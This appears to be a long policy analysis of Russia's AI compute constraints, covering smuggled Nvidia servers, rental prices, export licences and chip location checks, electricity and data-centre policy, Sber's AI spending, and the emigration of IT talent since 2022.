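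The servers, worth $300 million, went to two Russian trading companies, according to The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia*. TechSpot gives an average price of $260,000 per server, or about $33,000 per chip including its share of the server. Legal buyers in the West were paying roughly the same at the time, so the export price shows no obvious mark-up. The trading companies presumably added a margin, but their prices to the final users aren't public.

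Rental prices also hint at how much sanctions add to the cost. immers.cloud charges $37.37 an hour for eight H200s, or $4.67 per chip. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the international price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. Part of that gap has nothing to do with sanctions, since the H200 has more memory and hourly rental normally costs more than a long contract. Sanctions therefore probably add well under 100% to the price.

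Nover's *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia* pointed out that India isn't bound by American sanctions, which left it unclear what Washington could do about Shreya. Indian customs officers have no duty to enforce American resale controls, so the United States instead placed the company under blocking sanctions on 30 October 2024, a few days after Bloomberg's report. The servers had been in Russia for at least two months by then.

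### Hong Kong and Malaysia

More recent evidence comes from dealers' advertisements. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that offer restricted Nvidia chips to Russian buyers on Telegram. One of them, Foshan Runli Technology, has run a Russian-language channel since July 2023.

On 12 October 2026, Runli offered 80 servers with Nvidia's B300, a chip from 2025. It wrote that they were in Malaysia and would travel to Russia through Hong Kong. Each server holds eight chips, and a B300 does a little over twice as much arithmetic as an H100. The batch would therefore equal about 1,450 H100s, enough to pretrain GigaChat 4 in about 100 days.

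Runli's offer doesn't prove that it delivered anything, since it may have advertised stock that it doesn't have. But WireScreen also found trade records of Runli shipping semiconductors and servers to Russian companies within the past three years, so it does supply Russia with some kind of hardware.

Another Runli post offered two servers with eight H200s each, with import tax, customs clearance and full documentation included. Sellers can provide such paperwork because in 2022 Russia made it legal to import many goods without the manufacturer's consent. The trade can be legal in Russia even when it breaks American law, so sellers there have little reason to hide. RDW Computers, a Russian manufacturer, openly advertises a server that holds up to four H100s.

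### Three hundred small suppliers

A December 2026 investigation by the Finnish public broadcaster Yle, based on customs data, found that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million ($108 million) worth of Nvidia products since the invasion, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. The products came from over 300 suppliers in countries including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China, and most suppliers had made only one delivery.

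The total averages about $360,000 per supplier, not much more than the price of one of Shreya's servers. *Over $108 Million in Nvidia Chips Reached Russia Despite Sanctions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that nearly 80 of the firms are now on American or European sanctions lists. Such a network is still hard to stop, because sanctioning a company that has already made its only delivery does little to prevent another company from making the next one.

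Two of the intermediaries were Finnish. Luminor supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions, and prosecutors have charged Luminor's chief executive with violating the sanctions. Luminor says its cargo was not on the sanctions lists, according to Faisal. Finnlife appears in the records as a logistics intermediary for computer equipment that went from Turkey to Mayak. Finnlife's owner denies any violation and says that EU customs cleared the goods.

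Russia also gets chips through Central Asia. Dobrynin reports that many sellers in China and India fear being sanctioned themselves, so Russia has to fall back on countries such as Kazakhstan, which cannot obtain chips quickly or in large numbers.

### What the smuggling statistics count

Yle's total cannot include every Nvidia chip that reached Russia, because it is only about a third of the value of Shreya's servers. It most likely counts goods declared to customs as Nvidia products and omits H100s inside servers declared under Dell's name. If so, official records of "Nvidia" imports leave out the hardware that matters most for training.

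Other statistics include far too much. Russia bought $1.7 billion worth of Intel and AMD chips in 2023, and investigators traced $4 billion worth of American semiconductors to a single address in Hong Kong, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Nvidia-chipek jutnak az orosz hadiiparhoz* (2026). Most chips in this trade are ordinary processors, memory and small components for computers, factories and weapons. They are of little use for training a language model.

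Even some Nvidia products fall into this group. Morales (2026) reports in *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* that Ukrainian experts have found Nvidia's Jetson modules in the wreckage of Russian drones and missiles. A Jetson is a computer about the size of a bank card. It can run a trained model, for example to recognise a target in a camera image, but training a large language model on Jetsons would be impractical.

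The military also wants larger chips. Miller writes in *In the global AI boom, Russia is conspicuously absent* that Russia has smuggled thousands of chips for AI-enabled drones, including high-end GPUs. Any chips that go to arms makers are unavailable to Sber or Yandex.

The broader trade shows that Russian importers can arrange and pay for purchases worth billions of dollars. At Shreya's prices, the $1.7 billion spent on Intel and AMD chips in 2023 would have bought about 50,000 H100s. But ordinary processors are much easier to obtain than H100s, because thousands of shops and distributors sell them and a buyer can order a few boxes at a time.

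### Could gray imports supply 100,000 chips?

A hundred thousand H100s would fill 12,500 servers like Shreya's. At Shreya's prices, the servers would cost about $3.3 billion. At its pace, they would take more than four and a half years to arrive, and by then the chips would be badly out of date.

Newer chips would reduce the number of servers needed. With B300s, the 145,000 H100-equivalents for the yardstick run would fit into about 8,000 servers, or a hundred batches like the one Runli advertised. Leading laboratories increasingly use Nvidia's racks of 72 recent chips, which would be much harder to smuggle because each rack weighs over a tonne, needs liquid cooling and is difficult to install without the manufacturer's help.

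The chips also have to exchange results after every training step, and any delay leaves them idle. Inside one of Shreya's servers, each H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes of data a second with the others, while a typical connection to another server carries about 50 gigabytes a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs roughly as many network adapters, thousands of switches and an enormous number of optical cables, all compatible with one another. A buyer who collects servers from hundreds of dealers will get different models with different network parts, and may end up with many small clusters instead of one large one.

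Repairs are another difficulty. Most interruptions in a large training run only require a restart, but some chips fail permanently, and owners without a warranty need spares or an independent repair shop. China has such shops, and GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes technicians there who salvage parts from dead boards of banned GPUs. Russian owners could use similar services, though each repair would take time.

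Large purchases are also easier to detect. Shreya's shipments appeared in databases that anyone can pay to search, and journalists reported them within two months of the last recorded shipment. A purchase ten times the size would attract attention from Dell, Nvidia and American investigators much sooner. It would also need banks willing to process billions of dollars in payments despite the American threat to cut them off.

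Smuggling on this scale is possible in principle, because Chinese buyers have probably managed it. In a 2025 report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because little is known about this trade. Their central estimate was 140,000, almost exactly the number of H100s the yardstick run needs and about 16 times the number of chips Shreya delivered.

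Chinese buyers, however, have far more money than Russian ones and are close to both the factories that assemble the servers and Hong Kong's dealers. They can also buy ordinary servers and network equipment legally, so they need to smuggle only the AI chips, whereas the controls on Russia cover nearly everything in a data centre. Even in China, the smuggled chips went to many buyers, so the total does not show that any one of them assembled a cluster of 100,000 chips.

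Since many of Russia's suppliers are Chinese, Russian buyers also compete with Chinese ones for the same chips. RBC-Ukraine, citing Gamers Nexus, reports that the illegal supply of H100s and H200s to Russia through China was disrupted. The middlemen ran short and tried to order from an independent American IT company, which refused for fear of prosecution. If the account is right, a shortage in China quickly reduces Russia's supply.

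In November 2026 CNews reported that hundreds of thousands of H200s were lying idle in Hong Kong, which is on the main smuggling route, because Beijing would not allow them into mainland China. These would be more than enough for the yardstick run. But Chinese technology companies badly need the chips and are hoping for permission to import them. A company that resold a large number to Russia would risk American sanctions and its future supply from Nvidia. A few hundred could easily leak out, but 100,000 would be very hard to divert unnoticed.

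Gray imports can therefore probably increase Russia's stock by several thousand to perhaps 20,000 H100-equivalents a year. The upper figure is roughly Shreya's pace sustained for twelve months. This growth would support larger successors to GigaChat 4, but it would not let Russia catch up with the frontier, where OpenAI alone added about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2025.

### Renting chips abroad

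A Russian developer could also rent chips abroad over the internet instead of importing them. At $2.35 per chip-hour, the 3.4 million chip-hours for GigaChat 4's pretraining would cost about $8 million. The yardstick run would take 348 million chip-hours and cost about $820 million, far less than buying the hardware.

The smaller job, renting 1,400 H100s for three months, would be fairly easy to disguise. It is an ordinary contract for a cloud company, and a front company in the Gulf or Central Asia could plausibly sign it. If the provider asked few questions, it might never learn who was using the chips. There is no good public evidence that Sber or Yandex has trained a model this way, but such a contract would leave far fewer traces than a shipment of servers.

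A contract for 145,000 H100s would be harder to get. Few clusters are that large, and by spring 2026 demand was so high that even small customers struggled to find chips at short notice. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity was sold out. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. A provider renting out about half as much capacity as Colossus 1 would want to know exactly who the customer was and whether they could pay.

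Most providers of this size also depend on the United States. As of May 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also lists very large planned sites in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but these rely on American chips and, in the Emirates, on American partners. Their owners would put the whole investment at risk by renting a large share to a sanctioned Russian bank. Yandex is not under American blocking sanctions, but a provider might be just as cautious with it.

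Yandex used to own a data centre in Finland. Its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business in July 2024, kept the Finnish site and now rents out AI chips under the name Nebius. Epoch AI estimated from the planned power supply that a new Nebius site in New Jersey could hold about 380,000 H100-equivalents. That would be many times the computing power of all the AI chips in Russia.

### New licences and location checks

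On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen. The rule followed reports that restricted chips were reaching China through companies in Malaysia and Singapore. Its title, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, indicates that the Bureau is also concerned about foreigners using the chips over the internet. Requiring a licence lets the Bureau ask who will own and use the chips before they leave the factory.

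Three days later, Runli warned its Russian customers that stock in Malaysia or Hong Kong "no longer guarantees the possibility of legal re-export". Sending such chips on to Russia was already illegal under American law. The new rule makes it harder for dealers to build up stock in Malaysia. It does nothing about servers already there, and dealers may move to countries not on the new list, such as India or Serbia.

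A chip that could prove its location would make smuggling easier to detect. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that no other machine can send the reply in its place. The server measures the time between sending the message and receiving the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur measures a round trip of 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. For a chip in Moscow, more than 8,000 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 80 milliseconds.

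The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks on exported AI chips. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that could report which country its chips were in, but customers could choose whether to install it.

Location checks would have little effect on the H100s already in Russia, and the owner of a newer chip could keep it offline so that it never responded. Authorities could at least use the missing response to identify which buyer to investigate. That might not worry a front company that makes one delivery and disappears, but it would worry the established distributor that sold the servers to that company. To stop a chip from working in Russia, the manufacturer would have to design it to shut down unless it regularly received a new permit. Nvidia has publicly opposed building any such switch into its chips.

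## Can cheap electricity and state money make up for missing chips?

Running all of the roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents that Russia probably has would take about 28 megawatts. The country's power stations met a peak load of 166,155 megawatts in December 2025, according to TASS's *Electricity consumption in Russia up 2.1% in Q1* (2026), so a shortage of electricity doesn't explain why Russian training runs are small. Cheap electricity would save a Russian developer very little on a frontier-scale run, because the chips cost so much more than the power. Money is more useful, and Sber has a good deal of it, but Sber can't buy chips freely, and the leading American companies spend dozens of times as much.

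### What cheap power is worth

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Its share of the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly doubles that, to about 1.4 kilowatts. The 145,000 H100s needed for the yardstick run would therefore draw

145,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 203 MW

which is a little less than the 230 megawatts estimated earlier from Amazon's site in Indiana. Over 100 days, or 2,400 hours, they would use about 490 gigawatt-hours. That electricity costs about $24 million at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and $49 million at 10 cents. At $30,000 each, the chips cost $4.35 billion. Halving the price of power thus saves about $24 million, or 0.6% of the price of the chips, which would buy some 800 more H100s.

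Comparing the electricity saved in a single run with the full price of the chips understates the saving, since the owner will use them for years. Over four years of constant use, an H100 and its share of the equipment consume about 49,000 kilowatt-hours, so electricity that is 5 cents cheaper per kilowatt-hour saves about $2,450, or 8% of the purchase price. This saving is useful, but sanctions can easily cost the buyer more. Electricity accounts for only 7 to 14 cents of the $4.67 an hour that immers.cloud charges for an H200.

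Cheap electricity especially helps developers who run older chips, since an A100 needs nearly twice as much electricity as an H100 for the same amount of arithmetic. But a developer would still need about 460,000 A100s for the yardstick run.

Power that is available immediately can also be worth far more than its price. American companies with billions of dollars' worth of chips on order sometimes wait years for a grid connection, and they would pay double to avoid the wait. Russian companies rarely have this problem, because they have few chips to power.

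### How cheap is Russian electricity?

Russian consumers paid an average final price of 6.4 roubles per kilowatt-hour in 2024, according to Meduza's *Putin reportedly orders government to keep Russia’s electricity prices 20% lower* (2026). That is 6.9 US cents at the average exchange rate for 2024, or 7.8 cents at the November 2026 rate of about 82 roubles to the dollar.

Prices vary widely by region. RUSENERGO's *Структура и объем затрат на производство в июне 2026 года* lists how much electricity one Moscow supplier bought in each region in June 2026 and what it paid. A large data centre would negotiate its own terms, so the differences between regions are more informative than the exact prices.

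| Place | Roubles per kWh | US cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Tyumen (Western Siberia) | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Omsk (Western Siberia) | 6.7 | 8.1 |
| Tomsk (Western Siberia) | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Moscow | 8.6 | 10.5 |
| United States, industrial average | | 8 to 9 |
| Texas, industrial average | | About 6 |
| China, typical industrial price | | 8 to 9 |
| Chinese provinces with discounts for data centres | | 5 to 6 |
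| Saudi Arabia, industrial tariff | | About 5 |

The foreign electricity prices are approximate figures for 2024 and 2025. Tyumen, which has plenty of gas, can compete on price with Texas and Saudi Arabia, but electricity in Moscow costs more than in most of the places where American and Chinese companies build data centers.

Experts disagree about how Russian electricity prices compare with China's. Meduza relays the view that Chinese companies pay some of the lowest prices in the world, and that only Russian companies pay less. Sergei Sasim, who directs a power industry research centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, calculates that Russian households pay 15–20% less than Chinese ones in dollars but that industry pays almost the same, The Moscow Times reports. He adds that a proper comparison would account for the exchange rate, taxes and subsidies. China also stopped buying Russian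 electricity in 2026 because it cost more than China's own, according to the regional news agency PrimaMedia. Any Russian price advantage over China is therefore probably small.

Vladimir Putin has reportedly ordered the government to keep Russian electricity prices 20% below China's in its long-term power plan. Sasim considers this impossible because either the budget or the industry would have to cover the difference, and the government has set aside no money for it.

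### The case for Siberia and for Rosatom's sites

AI models can be trained far from their users because training, unlike running a chatbot, doesn't need a fast connection to them. For this reason, the Energy Ministry wants AI data centres in Siberia, where it thinks there is enough power, according to the trade publication ServerNews. The region has some of the world's largest hydroelectric plants, on the Angara and Yenisei rivers. The ministry also suggests building new power plants next to coal mines and at gas fields with spare capacity, and it is drafting a programme for data centres in coal-mining regions, as Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the parliament's newspaper, reported on 1 December 2026.

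Timur Kotlyar, who heads the energy engineering company Nord Energy, gave the news agency Prime a more cautious estimate. He thinks Siberia could take several large data centres of 100 to 200 megawatts each, with a combined capacity of 0.6 to 1 gigawatt. New power plants and lines could raise that to 1.5 to 2 gigawatts. He warned that the spare power is unevenly spread and that some districts already expect shortages. He recommends that data centres generate some of their own electricity, though he has an interest in this because his company sells them power systems. Even 0.6 gigawatts would power about three clusters of 145,000 H100s each.

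Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, is planning large data centres beside its power stations. It already has one next to the Kalinin plant, north-west of Moscow, with a design capacity of 48 megawatts. That is enough to power about 34,000 H100s, which is probably more than Russia has. A single large reactor produces about a gigawatt, enough for almost five yardstick clusters.

The nuclear programme will take a long time to add much power. World Nuclear News' *Russia plans to add 30 GW nuclear capacity, expand exports* reports that Rosatom plans 38 new units by 2042 but will close 13 units, totalling 10 gigawatts, over the next ten years, so some of the new reactors will only replace old ones. Putin wants the government to plan data centres together with new power stations, including nuclear and coal-fired ones, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout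 to Russia's AI ambitions*.

### Why the power is often in the wrong place

Roughly three quarters of Russia's commercial data-centre space is in and around Moscow, close to customers and engineers. ServerNews writes that the capital had reportedly run out of power for new data centres in February 2026. The average Moscow rack, a cabinet that holds servers, cost 170,800 roubles in the second quarter of 2026, 15.7% more than a year earlier, according to CNews' *Цена стойки в российских ЦОДах резко пошла вверх. Рост достигает 30%* (2026).

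Siberia has power shortages too. Cheap electricity drew so many cryptocurrency miners to the Irkutsk region that the government banned mining in the south of the region until 2031. The ban doesn't cover AI, but a new AI data centre there would depend on the same overloaded power lines.

The Energy Ministry favours small sites of about 30 megawatts because grid companies can connect them quickly, while a site of 200 to 300 megawatts needs much more construction. A small site could hold about 21,000 H100s, far more than the 1,400 or so that GigaChat 4's pretraining needed for 100 days. The yardstick run would need seven such sites, and their chips would have to exchange results between cities throughout the run, which is possible but much harder than training in one building. The Stolypin Institute, a Russian economic think tank, has suggested building several data centres of up to 200 megawatts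 in Eastern Siberia and linking them.

Estimates of the cost of connecting a data centre to the grid vary widely. Andrei Maksimov, who heads the Energy Ministry's department for developing the power industry, puts it at about 2% of the cost of building the site, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. The technology magazine Computerra puts it at up to 25% of the budget and reports that the connection can take longer than construction. Maksimov's figure may be for a typical site and Computerra's for the worst cases. The delay could matter more than the fee to a developer whose chips lose value every month.

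Western makers of cooling systems, backup power supplies and gas engines mostly left Russia in 2022, and France's Schneider Electric sold its Russian business to local managers. Russian and Chinese suppliers have filled much of the gap. MWS, the cloud company of the telecoms group MTS, has proposed building data centres in Siberia and the Far East with Chinese partners. Replacing Western equipment adds cost and delay. It is still far easier than replacing Nvidia's chips, because many more companies can make a transformer or a chiller.

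Ukrainian attacks are another risk. In November 2025 drones set fire to the Shatura power station, east of Moscow. Kiselev writes in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026) that Russian energy companies are paying for air defence themselves, and in September 2026 the broadcaster Vesti reported that the cost of defending against drones might be added to electricity bills. A short power cut would set a training run back only a few hours, because the developer can restart from the last checkpoint, but losing a large power transformer could stop it for months. Siberia is safer than Moscow, but Ukrainian drones reached a refinery there, in Tyumen, in October 2025.

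### Idle data centres and the charge for reserved power

Russia's official figures for data centres make the industry look larger than it is. The company that runs the national grid counted 5.38 gigawatts of data centres and cryptocurrency mines after nine months of 2026, an increase of 24.4%. The consultancy NF Group puts commercial, state and corporate data centres at about 1.8 gigawatts. Miners probably account for most of the difference.

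Another official figure supports this. The Energy Ministry says data centres used 2.2% of Russia's electricity in 2025. The country used 1.161 trillion kilowatt-hours, so data centres drew an average of 2.9 gigawatts. That is well above the full capacity of all the data centres in NF Group's count, so the ministry must be counting miners as data centres.

Maksimov told the upper house of parliament in November that the sites already connected are less than 40% loaded and that there is nothing close to a shortage. He almost certainly did not mean miners, because they run their machines around the clock. If he meant NF Group's 1.8 gigawatts, about 1.1 gigawatts are unused, enough for five yardstick clusters. No developer could use that capacity for one huge training run, because it is spread over many buildings, most of them designed for ordinary servers. But it supports the view that Russia's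 shortage of servers is worse than its shortage of power.

Maksimov says filling the connected sites would cost tens of trillions of roubles, mostly for servers, but that seems too high. At the same cost per gigawatt as Amazon's site in Indiana, 1.1 gigawatts of AI computing would come to about 2.9 trillion roubles ($35 billion), which is still more than eight times Sber's AI budget for 2026.

Companies often reserve more power than they use, and other customers end up paying for the unused lines. The Energy Ministry therefore wants a "take or pay" rule that would charge data centres and cryptocurrency miners for the power they reserve, whether or not they use it. An earlier draft was sent back for revision in July, according to the business daily Kommersant, and the energy minister sent a new one to the prime minister on 30 October, Lenta.ru reports. By late November the government had not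 made a final decision.

The new rule would start on 1 January 2027 and apply to sites of 670 kilowatts or more, according to Vesti, which cites the newspaper Vedomosti. It would change the fee for delivering electricity, not the price of the electricity itself. Today a site can reserve 10 megawatts, use 3 and pay delivery fees on little more than those 3. Under the proposal, it would eventually pay delivery fees on at least 7.

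| Size of site | Minimum share of reserved power to pay for |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 megawatts | 70% at once |
| 5 to 50 megawatts | 15% at first, rising to 70% over four years |
| Over 50 megawatts | 10% at first, rising to 70% over six years |

The rule would also cover existing sites, and the ministry would count the years since each site was connected as part of its transition period. Data-centre operators warn that rack rents could rise by 20–25%. Some industry representatives told Vedomosti that the government wants data centres to pay for repairs to an underfunded grid.

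The charge would barely affect a fully equipped AI cluster, which runs day and night and uses well over 70% of its reserved power. But it would be expensive for a developer still waiting for chips. Suppose Sber reserved 200 megawatts in the hope of a frontier-scale run but could obtain only 20,000 H100s, which draw 28 megawatts. After six years it would pay delivery fees on 140 megawatts, five times what it used. The rule would therefore discourage Russian companies from reserving power before they have chips.

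The ministry nevertheless expects data-centre demand to reach 15.3 gigawatts within about five years. AI chips can account for very little of that growth. Gray-market traders can probably import little more than 20,000 H100-equivalents a year, and 20,000 would add only 28 megawatts of demand. It would take about seven million H100s to use ten gigawatts.

### What the 40 trillion roubles would buy

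Reuters' *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss* (2025) puts the investment needs of Russia's power sector at 40 trillion roubles ($506 billion) for generation and another 5 trillion for grids over 16 years. The 40 trillion figure is easy to mistake for an AI budget because Sber's Alexander Vedyakhin gave it in an interview about AI.

The sum matches the national power plan, which runs to 2042. According to Meduza, the plan would add 88.5 gigawatts of capacity and modernise another 66.4 gigawatts for about 40 trillion roubles. The plan's estimate for grids is about 17 trillion roubles, much higher than Vedyakhin's. Most of this electricity would go to homes, factories and railways, and the 200 megawatts for the yardstick run would be 0.2% of the new capacity.

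According to Prime, the Energy Ministry would like data centres to build their own power stations. The plan also gives a rough upper limit on what that would cost. Even if the whole 40 trillion roubles went on new plants and none on modernisation, a gigawatt would cost about 450 billion roubles. At that rate, 200 megawatts would cost 90 billion roubles, or $1.1 billion. This is a quarter of the price of the chips, and the plant should last several times as long as they do.

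Nobody has decided who will pay for the plan. Russia now finances most new power stations through surcharges on the wholesale market, which raise prices for everyone. If that continues, the ministry expects the final price to double to 12.8 roubles per kilowatt-hour by 2042. That is an average increase of just under 4% a year, close to the central bank's inflation target. If the ministry did not adjust its forecast for inflation, the real price of power would stay roughly the same.

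### Sber's budget and the state's

Sber spent just over 100 billion roubles on AI in 2024 and 150 billion in 2025, and planned to spend 350 billion in 2026, according to Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025). Herman Gref, the bank's chief executive, said almost all of it would go to generative AI.

The 2026 budget of $4.3 billion would buy about 145,000 H100s at $30,000 each, but it also has to cover staff, buildings and the computers that serve Sber's customers. A complete data centre for the yardstick run would cost over $7 billion. At this rate of spending, Sber could pay for one over several years if someone were allowed to sell it the equipment. Outside experts put the cost of developing GigaChat 4 at 4 to 6 billion roubles, less than 2% of the 2026 budget.

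Yandex reports equipment spending for the whole group and gives no separate figure for AI. Its revenue in 2024 was about 1.1 trillion roubles ($13 billion), but most of that has to cover the costs of taxis, deliveries and online shopping, so it could hardly match Sber's AI budget for long.

Money on the scale needed for large models comes mainly from Sber, which the state controls but which pays for AI out of its banking profits. The first federal AI project, for 2021 to 2024, had a planned federal budget of around 25 billion roubles, a sixth of what Sber spent in 2025. *The Kremlin*, a survey by the Indian think tank Gateway House, calls the state the main financier of Russian AI, which is true of many start-ups. The Skolkovo technology hub near Moscow exempts promising companies from tax and gives them grants of up to $5 million, enough for only about 170 H100s, while state funds and companies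 invest directly.

The state helps more as a customer. A law that the lower house of parliament passed in July 2026 gives preference in public purchasing to AI models that pass an official security check. The private market is still small. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026) puts sales of AI software in Russia at 25 billion roubles in 2025, a fourteenth of Sber's AI budget for 2026. But demand is growing quickly. The use of rented AI chips was up 507% in the first half of 2026.

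The government also takes computing capacity away from private companies. Under a presidential decree, commercial data centres must set aside 10% of their space and power for state needs. In November, some operators asked customers which racks they could give up, and warned that the operator would choose for any customer who did not reply.

### A modest national target

Russia's national AI strategy, revised in February 2024, aims to raise the combined computing power of the country's supercomputers from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least 1 exaflop by 2030. One exaflop is 10^18 FLOP per second, which a thousand H100s can reach at the precision developers normally use for training.

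The target is more demanding than that, because the 2022 figure is the sum of the Top500 results for Russia's seven listed machines. The Top500 measures 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations and which AI chips do much more slowly than the lower-precision arithmetic used to train AI. By this measure, JUPITER, a German research machine with 23,536 chips, reaches about 1 exaflop. Russia's goal for 2030 is therefore roughly equal to JUPITER, which was already running in 2025, and to a sixth of the yardstick cluster.

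Russia may already be close to an exaflop of computing capacity. Its estimated 20,000 H100-equivalents would supply most of that if they were all H100s and the government counted them. Outsiders can't check, because companies with smuggled chips have good reason to keep them out of public rankings such as the Top500. As of 2025, the newest Russian machines on that list dated from 2021.

### Interest rates, the war and foreign rivals

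High interest rates add far more to the cost of a Russian data centre than cheap electricity saves. The central bank kept its key rate at 21% for over seven months from October 2024 and had cut it only to 16% by the end of 2025. Borrowing $7 billion to build a data centre would cost $1.1 billion a year in interest at 16%, compared with $350 million for a company that can borrow at 5%. The difference is more than eight times the roughly $90 million a year that the data centre would save by paying 5 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 10. Rouble inflation reduces the real burden of the debt, but the chips are priced in dollars and become outdated within a few years. Sovcombank, a Russian bank, forecast that capital spending on new data centres in Russia would fall by a third in 2026, according to ServerNews.

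AI also competes with the war for public money. The 2026 federal budget allotted about 12.9 trillion roubles to defence, and the government raised value-added tax from 20% to 22% that January to help pay for it. At that rate, Russia spends enough on defence every ten days to buy 145,000 H100s. The government could find the money for frontier AI if it considered the technology vital to the war, so the small size of its AI programmes partly reflects its priorities.

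| Spender | Plan | Dollars per year |
|---|---|---|
| Russian federal AI project | About 25 billion roubles for 2021–2024 | 0.08 billion |
| Sber | 350 billion roubles for AI in 2026 | 4.3 billion |
| Alibaba | 380 billion yuan for AI and cloud computing over three years from 2025 | About 18 billion |
| ByteDance | 160 billion yuan in capital spending for 2026 | About 23 billion |
| Russian defence budget | 12.9 trillion roubles for 2026 | About 157 billion |
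| Amazon | Capital spending for 2026 | About 200 billion |

These plans cover slightly different things. Amazon's includes warehouses, for example, while Sber's includes salaries. Still, Amazon planned to spend about as much every eight days as Sber budgeted for AI in a year. The Chinese companies planned to spend only four to five times as much as Sber, and they too have trouble buying the best chips.

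Vedyakhin argues that Russia doesn't need to match such sums. He told Reuters that heavy spending on AI infrastructure may never pay off because the technology changes so fast, and that Russia is immune to an AI bubble because it has not invested too much. He might be right about the returns, but his bank more than doubled its own AI budget for the following year, and sanctions would have stopped it from building on an American scale. He thinks Russia needs at least two or three original models that public services, hospitals and schools can use without sending confidential data abroad. A few thousand chips are enough for that. Beyond that, he is counting on the skill of Russia's programmers and mathematicians to make up for what the country lacks in numbers.

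## How much AI talent has Russia lost since 2022?

About a tenth of Russia's IT workers left the country in 2022. Some have returned, though probably fewer than the government claims. Nobody seems to have counted the AI specialists who left, but the open-source programmers who left had been more active than those who stayed. Russia still has enough engineers to train models like GigaChat 4, but it is short of people who have built very large computing clusters. Some of those it had now build them for Nebius, the foreign part of the old Yandex.

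### IT workers who left

IT workers left in two waves, the first after the invasion in February 2022 and the second after Vladimir Putin ordered a partial mobilisation that September. The Bell's *Russia’s IT exodus and the Kremlin’s futile efforts to reverse it* cites a source close to the digital ministry who put the first wave at 35,000 people and the second at 70,000 to 80,000. An industry association estimated in March 2022 that 50,000 to 70,000 had already left, so the source's figure for the first wave may be too low.

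The official total is similar. In December 2022 Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, or 10% of the IT workforce, had left and were still abroad, according to Interfax's *About 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022* (2022). He added that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies. An engineer in Yerevan can help train a model in Moscow, so at first Russia lost far fewer IT workers than the number who left the country.

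The ministry's method for calculating its total is unclear. Earlier that year it had obtained data from mobile operators on the SIM cards of people who left and came back, according to Interfax's *IT sector's backbone staff remains in Russia* (2022). Such data miss emigrants who switch to a foreign number, and they can make a short visit look like a return.

*Digital Traces of Brain Drain* (Wachs, 2022) measured departures independently of the government, using profiles on GitHub, the main website where programmers share code. Of 15,543 active developers who listed a Russian location in February 2021, 11.1% listed another country by November 2022, compared with 2.8% of developers from ten other countries in the region. Another 13.2% of the Russian group had removed their location or entered an invalid one, and 3.5% had deleted their accounts.

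Subtracting the normal turnover in the other countries leaves about 8% who openly moved because of the war. If everyone who hid their location or deleted their account had also emigrated, the figure would be 20%. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, because people who stayed also had a reason to hide, since GitHub had suspended accounts linked to sanctioned Russian companies that April. Bloomberg's *Ukraine War Brain Drain From Putin’s Russia Is Far From Over* gives an estimate of 11% to 28%, which appears to come from the same data without the correction for normal turnover.

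Wachs also found that the developers who left had contributed significantly more code than those who stayed and were more central in the collaboration network. The tenth who left therefore accounted for more than a tenth of the work. Open-source programmers aren't typical of all IT workers, but they are probably closer to AI engineers than the average employee in a bank's IT department is.

In *russia's IT Industry Loses Personnel and Control* (2025), Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service gives a much lower total of just over 20,000 departures in three years. This is odd, since Ukraine has reason to exaggerate Russia's losses. Perhaps the service left out emigrants who kept their Russian jobs, who made up 80% of Shadayev's 100,000.

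### How many came back?

In April 2024 Russia's digital ministry said that two thirds of the tech workers who had left were back, according to The Moscow Times' *Two-Thirds of Tech Workers Who Fled Country Have Returned, Russia Says* (2024). That would leave about 33,000 of the original 100,000 abroad. The ministry seems to have been responding to a newspaper report published the same day, in which an immigration consultancy said demand for European residence permits among Russian tech workers had jumped 233%.

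The ministry's earlier evidence was thin. Shadayev based his June 2023 claim of "quite significant" returns on figures from recruitment websites and conversations with companies, according to Interfax's *Some Russian IT specialists returning home*.

Surveys of emigrants point to far fewer returns. The Bell's *Are Russia's war emigrants heading home?* reports that no more than 8% of the post-invasion emigrants surveyed by the OutRush research project had returned since summer 2023. Other estimates range from 15% to 45%. The OutRush figure covers emigrants of every profession and leaves out anyone who returned before that summer, and people who go home may stop answering surveys about life abroad. But Shadayev's 100,000 already excluded those who had come back by December 2022, so the ministry can be right only if most of the remaining emigrants returned within the next 16 months, which is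 hard to believe.

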